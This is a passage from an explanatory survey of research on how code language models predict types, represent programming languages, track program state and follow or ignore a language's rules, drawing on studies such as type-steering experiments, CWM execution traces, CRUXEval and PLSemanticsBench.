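Code models also have to keep track of what kind of value a variable holds. In the Python line `def area(r: float):`, the type annotation `float` means that `r` should be a number that can have a fractional part. Python and TypeScript programmers can leave these annotations out and ask a model to fill them in.

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested whether models work out types from how a program uses a variable or guess them from names. They took real programs in which a model predicted an annotation correctly, then renamed variables, renamed types or removed other annotations until the model got it wrong. None of these edits changes the right answer. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict the nonexistent type `Repository` instead of `dict`.

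The researchers then tried to restore the right answer by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden state. They calculated the vector at each layer from hundreds of program pairs:

```
v = average of ( h(original program) − h(edited program) )
```

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token before the annotation. Adding *v* at five adjacent layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors on TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Steering worked best in the later middle layers. The results cover five models. Worked examples in the prompt helped very little with the same errors.

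For comparison, in an earlier version of the study from 2024, Lucchetti and Guha replaced *v* with a random vector and also steered Python predictions with a vector calculated from TypeScript. The table shows the share of Python errors corrected in StarCoderBase, a code model with 1 billion parameters.

| Edit that caused the error | Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
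| Renaming types | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Removing annotations | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| Renaming variables | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| All of these | 36% | 27% | 16% |

The vector is the same for every program, so it can't contain the right type for each one. The model must work out `dict` or `float` some other way, and the success of the TypeScript vector suggests that the two languages share part of this process. But when variable names were changed, which is the edit that most directly tests whether a model relies on names, steering with the vector did only slightly better than steering with a random one.

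Memorization is another possible explanation. Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge that most of the models were trained on the original programs. Steering might partly cancel the effect of the strange names, so that the model reproduces the annotation it memorized. Repeating the experiment with programs written after the models were trained would help to distinguish memorization from type inference.

### Do programming languages share representations?

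A model trained on many programming languages could learn each one separately or reuse much of the same structure. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this by having two base models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, translate programs between seven languages. The researchers converted the hidden states at every layer into token scores, as Geva and colleagues did for facts.

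When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, it had to produce `..`, the Rust symbol for a range of numbers. At that position, the intermediate layers gave high scores to words such as `interval`, `range` and `until`, which are not keywords in either language. In general, English words and keywords from several programming languages became more likely from about the middle layer onwards, before the right token overtook them in later layers.

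This method can express a hidden state only as tokens, and most programming keywords are English words, so the results don't establish that the models translate through English. A state that represents the idea of a range would probably score highly for `range` whether or not English plays any special role. C++ and C# keywords also appeared often, but these languages have some of the largest keyword lists in the study, which makes matches more likely.

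Kargaran and colleagues also compared hidden states for 581 programs, each available in all seven languages. They measured how often the hidden states for two versions of a program were more similar to each other than to those for any other program. Just before the final layer, this was true about 90% of the time on average. However, the versions generally use the same variable names and often the same comments, so many of them could have similar hidden states even if the models don't represent what the programs do.

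Switching neurons off gives more direct evidence. In Llama 3.1, disabling the neurons most specific to one language usually made predictions worse mainly in that language. This didn't work well for C# and Java, whose neurons overlap more with those of other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had a clearly separate set of neurons. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model turns its hidden state into tokens. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports both language-specific and universal neurons, with shared concepts in the middle layers.

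Researchers can also change a model's choice of language separately. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) calculated vectors for pairs of programming languages and pairs of code libraries. Adding a vector made three models much more likely to use the chosen language or library when the prompt didn't specify one, and it often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the other one in the pair. The Othello model that learned two games had a similar switch between rules.

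### What is a variable for?

Variables also differ in the job they do. The following code finds the number, sum and minimum of a list of prices:

```
for x in prices:
    n += 1             stepper: moves through predictable values
    total += x         gatherer: accumulates values
    if x < low:
        low = x        most-wanted holder: keeps the best value so far
```

The statements that update `n` and `total` have almost the same syntax, but the variables have different roles. Jorma Sajaniemi defined eleven such roles in research on how people understand programs. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to label these roles automatically in 126,926 files of real code in five languages. Human reviewers checked the labels and found them much less reliable for some roles than for others.

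The researchers trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They paired each variable that had a given role with a similar one that did not, and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a variable with the role above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged about 0.91. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered the average by less than 0.02, so the probes did not depend much on names such as `total`.

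A harder test used 1,698 pairs in which an edit removed the variable's role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the program text. But they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and an edit lowers a probe's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the probe ranks the pair correctly but still misclassifies the edited variable. The hidden states therefore contain some information about what defines a role, but the probes also respond strongly to code that only looks as if the variable has that role.

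The information also appears only once the model has read enough of the statement. At one of the layers tested, probes that read the variable's first occurrence ranked these pairs correctly at a rate equal to or only slightly above chance, while probes that read the end of the statement were right 79% to 92% of the time. In `total = total + x`, a next-token model processes the first `total` before it reaches the expression that makes the variable a gatherer.

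### Looking for a single feature

The labels in a probe's training data tell it what to look for. Vasson and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which receive no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a very large set:

```
hidden state ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ
```

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for all text. The numbers f₁ to fₙ measure how active each feature is at the current token, and almost all of them are zero. A feature that was active exactly when a variable is a gatherer would suggest that the role is a unit in the model's own representation and not just a combination that a probe can find.

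In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active on many kinds of errors in code. When they increased its activity, the model produced an error message for error-free code. The feature attracted attention because it seemed to have a single meaning and an effect on the output that matched that meaning. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku in the line-break study, Claude 3 Sonnet had already been post-trained.

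For variable roles, single features did much worse than probes on the full hidden state. The ranges in this table span the five models.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC on similar variables | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.91 | 81–88% |
| State rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0.86–0.88 | 74–78% |
| 64 features | 0.85–0.88 | 72–75% |
| Best single feature | 0.72–0.78 | 62–71% |

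On the edited programs, even 64 features did no better than the text-only classifier. The autoencoder loses some of the information about roles when it rebuilds the state, and what remains is spread over many features. The features also tend to be broader than the roles. One feature associated with most-wanted holders was active on `min = x` in a search loop and on the word "lowest" in a sentence about air fares.

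The researchers then tested whether these features control the programs a model writes. They used short Python problems with tests and either added a feature's direction while the model wrote or removed it from the network. In the largest of three models, removal eliminated the intended role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across the three models, interventions both changed the role and produced a program that passed its tests 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points more often than interventions with random features, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

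Some of this damage is probably unavoidable. A program that adds up a list may need a gatherer unless the model finds another way to write it, so removing that role can break the program even if the intervention works as intended. But adding features also had little success. The study is good evidence that role information can be read from hidden states, though weak evidence that models use these particular directions when they write code.

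### When can the model use an answer?

A probe may recover a program's result well before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured this delay on short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also copied that hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the remaining layers. If the model gave the right digit, the state contained the answer in a form that the later layers could use.

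In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average gap between the first layer where the probe was right and the first where both tests succeeded was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the network. Across all 16 models tested, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the layers.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. A probe that guessed one of ten digits independently at each layer would have a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten layers, so the first correct reading could come too early by luck. The researchers reduced this problem by letting the probe answer that no digit was readable, and their main findings held when they required two or three correct layers in a row. The second test may also be too strict, because in the original prompt the later layers can still get information from the code.

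The delay helps to explain why two equivalent programs can get different answers. Chen and colleagues compared loops with versions that write out every repetition:

```
for i in range(3):         x = x + 2
    x = x + 2              x = x + 2
                           x = x + 2
```

The answer became readable at about the same layer whether the code was a loop or written out, but it reached a usable form more often for loops. In a version of the task with two variables that affect each other, copying the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks from the loop run into the written-out run closed 83% of the gap in the right digit's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying a feed-forward output from an unrelated program closed 30% of the gap and corrected none of the answers.

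Models also failed at different stages on different tasks. When the researchers increased the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of programs for which Qwen reached a usable answer and then lost it rose from 25% to 48%. When they increased the depth of function calls from one to three, the main problem was instead that the answer never became usable. Copying the earlier usable state into a later layer repaired about 48% of the cases where a model had lost the answer. In the repaired cases, the later layers had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

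## Can models work out what a program will do when it runs?

The programs in the last few experiments take only a few steps to run, but an ordinary loop can take thousands. A transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read the code must fit any chain of dependent calculations into its fixed number of layers.

### Loops and layers

Some long loops are easy. A loop that runs `x = x + 2` n times adds 2n to `x`, so a model can multiply instead of counting. The following loop is harder to shorten:

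```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
for m in moves:
    if m == "s":  a, b = b, a                      # swap two
    else:         a, b, c, d, e = b, c, d, e, a    # rotate all
```

These two moves can produce any order of the five numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of every length if it has to answer immediately. The proof assumes that the hidden states grow at most polynomially with the length of the input and that the numbers in them have limited precision.

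It also assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The circuits for NC¹ have simpler gates, but their number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Researchers usually assume that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰.

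Writing down the intermediate states removes this limit. For the moves `s r s r`, the model could write:

```
start   1 2 3 4 5
s       2 1 3 4 5
r       1 3 4 5 2
s       3 1 4 5 2
r       1 4 5 2 3
```

Each row depends only on the row above and the next move, so computing it takes the same small amount of work however long the program runs. The model reads each finished row as new input and can use all its layers again for the next one. A fixed-depth transformer can therefore solve the problem by writing one step per move. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, although the proof uses an idealised form of attention.

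*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps adds little power if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. It also cautions that even if a transformer can express a method, training may not find it. The theory doesn't give a length at which a given model must fail, so it can't explain a mistake on a ten-step program.

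### Tracking state without writing it down

A model can use fewer layers than there are moves by combining moves. In the example, `s` followed by `r` leaves `a` unchanged and gives `b`, `c`, `d` and `e` the old values of `c`, `d`, `e` and `b`. Applying this combined move twice gives the last row without computing the rows for the two `s` moves. If each layer combines neighbouring groups of moves, the groups can double in length at every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

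In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated whether models learn this method. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the objects' current order after every rearrangement, but never received the earlier orders as input.

Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. Some models seemed to combine groups of moves as described above, which the researchers call the associative algorithm. Others first worked out the parity, meaning whether the total number of two-object swaps was even or odd, and then used a similar grouping method to find the rest of the answer. In the example, `s` is one swap and `r` is equivalent to four, so only the `s` moves affect the parity. Knowing the parity rules out half of the 120 possible orders.

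To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first move in a sequence, which changed the answer. They then restored the original hidden states at one layer, for a growing number of positions from the start, until the original answer returned. If the model combines groups that double in size, information about the first move spreads to later positions, and the researchers should have to restore about twice as many positions at each deeper layer. That is what they found in the associative models. They also compared the two kinds of model in other ways:

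| Test | Associative | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring hidden states | The number of positions needed grows exponentially with depth | The same if the change kept the parity; otherwise almost all positions are needed after the early layers |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails, or works only at the last layer | Works from early layers onwards |
| Longer sequences | Parity and order start to fail at the same length | Parity stays right for longer than the order |
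| Attention | No heads that pick out odd moves | Some early heads attend to odd moves |

Restoring states gave results consistent with the other tests, and neither kind of model showed signs of simulating one move per layer. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the one that uses parity first. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned.

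In principle, a 12-layer model that doubled the size of its groups at every layer could handle 4,096 moves. But accuracy fell steeply on sequences only a little longer than those used in training, so the models had not learned a fully general version. The researchers note that a model using either algorithm would have to pass their tests for it, but that passing does not prove the model performs that exact computation. All the models were trained specifically on this task, and the study does not establish whether language models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text.

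### From short functions to long runs

*CRUXEval* (2024) introduced a standard test of whether models can predict what code does. It has 800 short Python functions and two tasks: predicting a function's output from its input, and finding an input that produces a given output. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a language model wrote the functions, and the benchmark excludes those that needed difficult arithmetic or many steps. The best open models at the time scored 44% on predicting outputs and 47% on finding inputs.

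Leading models have since almost solved the output task. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used 684 of the functions and also created ten new inputs for each.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

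GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed variables or rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. We would expect this if the model had partly memorised a public benchmark, but the scores alone can't establish that. Its errors on the new inputs were concentrated in certain functions, because if they had been spread randomly, it would have got all ten inputs right for only about 10% of the functions. The study used each model's default settings, so the models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

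All three models did worse when the new input made the program fail with an error. GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 only 15%. Spiess and colleagues suggest that models may invent a plausible output because they are prompted for one.

A model that can run code doesn't need to predict what the code will output. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, as an agent with tools, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, so the benchmark is informative only for models without tools.

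*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. Each of the 400 cases has a short run and a longer run of the same program. The models, which had no tools, predicted the output of both runs, as well as the values of selected variables at a point during a loop and just after it ended. In one case, the short run goes through the loop five times and the long run 1,002 times.

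| Model | Reasoning | Short run: output | Long run: output | Values during loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
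| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models did far better when they reasoned before answering, as we'd expect from the theory. But these are post-trained systems, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra sequential steps. The longer inputs also changed the numbers and the branches taken, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the length of the run. The questions about variables require several correct values at once. A model might also work out a contest program's final output by recognising the problem it solves, which would help less with finding the values halfway through a loop.

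Some programs were still far too difficult. On 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and every other model scored zero. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) also found low scores in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, which used 480 questions about tests in 12 real Python projects. The best of five models scored 37.7% overall, and only about 6% on questions about which assignment supplied the value used at each point. The researchers judged that 93% of that model's 299 wrong answers were misunderstandings of how the code ran, rather than formatting errors or small numerical slips.

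### Training on what happens between the lines

Developers can include records of execution in a model's training text, so that it doesn't have to infer execution from source code alone. Meta did this for Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025). Meta first trained the model to predict the next token on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then continued on another 5 trillion, 30 per cent of which came from execution traces and records of coding agents at work.

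Meta recorded traces of more than 120 million Python functions run on automatically generated inputs. It added about 70,000 traces of solutions to contest problems and traces of the tests in thousands of software projects. Another language model rewrote about 75 million of the function traces as descriptions in ordinary English.

To turn a run into text, Meta writes the source code first and marks where execution starts. Each step then gives the local variables followed by the line about to run, with special tokens between them. Two dots mean that a value hasn't changed. Consider this function, called with `n = 3`:

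```
def total(n):
    t = 10
    for k in range(n):
        t = t + k
    return t
```

Leaving out the special tokens, its trace is:

```
variables                        next line

{n: 3}                           def total(n):
{n: ..}                          t = 10
{n: .., t: 10}                   for k in range(n):
{n: .., t: .., k: 0}             t = t + k
{n: .., t: .., k: ..}            for k in range(n):
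{n: .., t: .., k: 1}             t = t + k
{n: .., t: 11, k: ..}            for k in range(n):
{n: .., t: .., k: 2}             t = t + k
{n: .., t: 13, k: ..}            for k in range(n):
{n: .., t: .., k: ..}            return t              result: 13
```

The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now includes program states that ordinary source code leaves out. To predict the `11` in the seventh row, the model has to add `k` to `t`, using values from earlier rows. Such tokens are rare in ordinary code. In CWM's traces of CRUXEval functions, each step uses about 12 tokens for the variables and about 11 for the line of code. Many of the variable tokens only repeat names or mark unchanged values, but execution still affects far more of the text than it does in ordinary code.

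Meta measured the effect of the traces by training smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the score for predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, and the score for finding inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%. Meta took these measurements before any post-training, so they are good evidence of what next-token prediction can teach when the text includes program states. The benchmark's short functions resemble many of those in the traces, so the gain would probably be smaller on very different programs.

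The traces didn't help the models fix bugs. Fixing a bug in a large project takes more than predicting what each line does. After further training on instructions, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, was 18.4% with traces and 18.6% without them. Adding the records of coding agents raised the score to 22.1%.

The full-sized CWM can answer in several ways, which makes it possible to see what the written steps contribute. Its scores for predicting CRUXEval outputs were:

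| How CWM answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Directly | 66.6% |
| In the trace format, skipping to the result | 58.1% |
| By writing the full trace | 87.7% |
| After reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

The two trace methods give the fairest comparison because they use the same model and format. Writing out the states raised the score by almost 30 points. Reasoning in ordinary language scored higher still, but it used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace, and CWM had also been trained with reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems.

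Meta also asked CWM whether 230 small programs would finish or run forever. It was right 94% of the time when it reasoned first and 37% when it answered directly. Always answering that the program finishes would have scored 50%. Qwen3-32B, another open model, also reached about 94% with reasoning, so this result isn't evidence that Meta's traces gave CWM an advantage.

### Where the simulated runs go wrong

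CWM writes out its steps, so researchers can find the step where a prediction fails. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, did this for CRUXEval and other tests. CWM got 85.0% of the CRUXEval outputs right, and only 0.8% of its runs failed because the trace became too long. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding runs that were cut off.

To investigate this, Rahmani nested functions, as in `f(g(h(x)))`. CWM was right every time at a depth of five for functions on numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, although there were only ten examples of each kind. For strings, Rahmani chose 15 functions that CWM handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%.

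| Nested string functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two | 75% |
| Three | 58% |
| Four | 39% |
| Five | 25% |

If each function in a chain of five had failed independently at its usual rate, CWM would have been right about 79% of the time. Nesting must therefore have made the individual steps harder. Rahmani's explanation is that the same characters can become different tokens depending on what surrounds them. For example, `-.` is one token on its own, but CWM receives `a-.-.b` as these five tokens:

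```
a    -    .-    .    b
```

CWM made a mistake when it had to split a string at `-.`. The token for `-.` doesn't appear among the string's tokens, so the model can't find it by matching tokens.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare CWM with a similar model that reads individual characters. The string functions may also have been more complicated than the others. Hidden intermediate results seem to be a smaller part of the problem. When Rahmani rewrote the failed programs to show more of these results, accuracy at a depth of five rose only from 25% to 28%.

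Long runs caused a different kind of error. Rahmani gave CWM programs that rearranged five variables up to 128 times. Its accuracy fell sharply on the longest programs, usually because it wrote a line that wasn't the next one in the program. In a three-variable example, `a`, `b` and `c` were 6, 8 and 6, and the next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead, then correctly gave that line's result as 6, 6 and 8.

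When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, CWM predicted the state with about 90% accuracy even at 128 steps. Rahmani concludes in the paper that the model can track state through a long run and that its main problem is choosing the next command. But according to the accompanying blog post, the test also inserted the correct state after every command. If so, the 90% measures how accurately CWM makes a single update, not whether it can make 128 in a row without help.

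In either case, CWM still has to track some information that its trace leaves out. The trace records the variables but not the line number, so the model has to work out which of many similar lines it is on. Adding the line number to each step would be a simple way to test whether this causes the invented commands.

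## Do models apply a language's rules or its common usage?

For most published code, a model gets the same answer whether it applies the language's rules or relies on what similar code usually does. To tell which method a model uses, researchers write programs for which the two methods give different answers.

### When `len` means `print`

In Python, `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it, but neither name is reserved. A program can give them new meanings in the same way as it gives `x` a value. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, illustrate this with a function for a model to complete:

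```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps the two functions. The table shows what two possible completions do when `x` is `"hello"`.

| Completion | Inner call | Outer call |
|---|---|---|
| `len(print(x))` | `print` returns the length, 5 | `len` displays 5 |
| `print(len(x))` | `len` displays `hello` and returns `None`, Python's empty value | `print` tries to measure the length of `None`, which causes an error |

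Python's rules require the first completion, but the second is what programmers normally write.

For the full test, the researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub that each used at least two built-in functions. They added a line to each that swapped two of its built-ins, which made the original code wrong. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the original code and to a corrected version. Every model they scored this way gave the wrong version a higher probability in every case.

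In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models generally gave the wrong version a higher probability relative to the right one. Training on ordinary code naturally produces this result. Suppose a small model gives the usual function name a probability of 0.9 and the swapped one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.99 and 0.001. The larger model has a lower loss on ordinary code, but after a swap it gives the wrong name 990 times the probability of the right one, compared with 90 times for the small model. Such swaps are so rare that ignoring them barely raises the training loss. The CodeGen family of code models did about equally badly at most sizes, but its models did worse after further training on Python alone, which fits the same explanation.

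The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Two Anthropic models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the wrong version, which looked like normal code.

Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, repeated this test on newer models.

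| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.65% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.80% | 14.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 94.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its 94% score comes from only a tenth of the test set, and the benchmark had been public since 2023, so it may have been in the model's training data. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper's conclusion that language models lack a deep understanding of code. Training the small models on a related task, finding inputs on which two similar programs behave differently, helped much less. When answering directly, GPT-4o mini rose to 5.35% and GPT-4.1 nano fell slightly to 2.50%.

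### Changing what the operators mean

PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark by Thimmaiah and colleagues, changes the language itself rather than a single function name in a program. Its programs use a small version of C with whole-number variables, assignments, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the language's grammar, a complete set of formal rules and a program, and the model has to give the final value of every variable.

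In one version of the test, the rules exchange the meanings of six pairs of operators:

```
+  and  -       <  and  >       == and !=
*  and  /       <= and >=       && and ||
```

This short program shows the effect:

```
i = 5;
while (i > 2) { i = i - 1; }
```

Under the usual rules, the loop counts down and `i` ends at 2. Under the swapped rules, `>` means "less than", and 5 is not less than 2, so the loop never starts and `i` stays at 5. A model that applied the new meaning of `-` but not the new meaning of `>` would get the answer wrong, because under those rules the loop would count upwards forever.

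In another version, unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The rules define each symbol, and the program does the same thing as before.

The table gives the percentage of correct final states for 162 programs that the researchers adapted from people's solutions to coding problems. They replaced meaningful variable names with random strings so that the models couldn't infer the answer from the names. The rules in the prompt are small-step. Llama answered with a chain of thought, and the other models are reasoning models.

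| Model | No rules in prompt | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Every model in the table did better with new symbols than with swapped operators. A new symbol has no learned meaning, so the model has to use the rule in the prompt. With a swapped `+`, that rule conflicts with what the model learned in training, where an enormous number of examples linked `+` with addition. The result is more convincing because models were at a disadvantage with the new symbols, which they split into several tokens, raising the median length of a program from 81 tokens to 142.

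In a separate multiple-choice test, most models matched rules, including the swapped ones, to English descriptions almost perfectly. Their failures therefore don't seem to come from trouble reading the rules.

A model can score very low without ignoring the new rules completely. If a program uses swapped operators 20 times, and a model has an independent one-in-eight chance of applying the usual meaning each time, it will get through the program without a mistake only about 7% of the time, which matches QwQ's score. Scores also depend on how the rules are written. With a second notation, K, which describes larger steps of computation, QwQ scored 71 on the swapped programs. But o3-mini scored 41 with K instead of 63, so neither notation is better for every model.

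The paper's title, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, fairly describes QwQ's result with small-step rules. It does not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 98% of the swapped programs right and can't have done so by giving the operators their usual meanings. Gemini had more trouble with longer and more complicated programs.

| Programs | Median lines | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
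|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Translated by a language model | 106 | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Randomly generated | 794 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

The randomly generated programs run only slightly longer than the translated ones (a median of 190 steps versus 180), but they contain far more code, deeper nesting and many more dependencies between variables. Gemini already made many mistakes on them under the usual rules, and new symbols hurt its performance almost as much as swaps did, so habit explains only some of its mistakes.

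Writing out every step was harder still. On the short programs, only four of the study's 11 models produced any completely correct traces, which had to list every rule and every intermediate state. Gemini had the best score, 35% under changed rules, compared with 32% under the usual ones. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of producing a long, exact trace rather than of overriding a habit.

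### What does a failure show?

QwQ got 93% of the short programs right without any rules in the prompt, so it had clearly learned what the operators normally mean. It got only 7% of the swapped programs right, which shows that it couldn't reliably replace those meanings with new ones. People have a similar problem when they have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. They can see the blue, but they hesitate because reading is automatic.

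A model can therefore have a strong habit and still have learned the ordinary version of the language accurately. The gap between swapped operators and new symbols is some evidence that a model has learned the usual meanings, because a model that had never learned what `+` means would not be expected to do worse with a swapped `+` than with an unfamiliar symbol.

One objection is that anyone who really understands a language's semantics should be able to treat its symbols as arbitrary labels. Thimmaiah and colleagues add that programmers do redefine operators. In Python, for example, a program can make `+` subtract:

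```
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
        return X(self.v - other.v)

print((X(10) + X(3)).v)        # 7
```

In this example, the program itself redefines `+`, and the new definition applies under Python's ordinary rules, so a model that predicts 13 has made a mistake about Python. The swapped rules in PLSemanticsBench instead test whether a model can adopt a different language.

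The swap of `len` and `print` belongs with the Python example because it is an ordinary assignment applied to unusual names. Failing that test is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't fully know Python than failing PLSemanticsBench is that it doesn't fully know C. The failures suggest that the models of 2023 had learned how people usually assign values, but not a rule for assignment that they could apply to any name. But the models were tested by comparing the probabilities they gave to two texts, or by having them choose quickly between the two. The test doesn't show what they could have worked out with more reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that reasoning can make a large difference.

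### Is the program valid?

Predicting a final state requires many correct steps, so a model might understand the new rules and still make a slip along the way. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore tried a task with a much shorter answer. The model has to say whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule describes the error. The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each, with one of these errors:

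- a `break` outside a loop
- a `continue` outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable that the program never declared

They tested only models with public parameters. The table gives accuracy on the human-written programs with small-step rules.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 |
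| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning first | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning first | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 87 | 78 | 45 |

Across all the models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. This is the opposite of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench, but DeepSeek-Qwen, the strongest model, still lost more points with swapped operators than with new symbols.

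The design of the test probably explains much of the reversal. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning the swap changes. A model that ignored the new rules could still recognise most of the valid programs and the other four kinds of error, which make up 83% of the test. No model scored above 81% on the human-written programs with swapped operators. DeepSeek-Qwen's 71% is therefore compatible with its 3% on final states in PLSemanticsBench. New symbols are a harder test here because they also replace keywords such as `break`, so a model that doesn't look up the symbols can't recognise a misplaced keyword.

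Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the supplied rules. Their most direct evidence is that accuracy on division by zero fell when `*` and `/` exchanged meanings. The overall scores for swapped operators are weaker evidence, because most of the programs don't require the new meanings.

### The same program in different words

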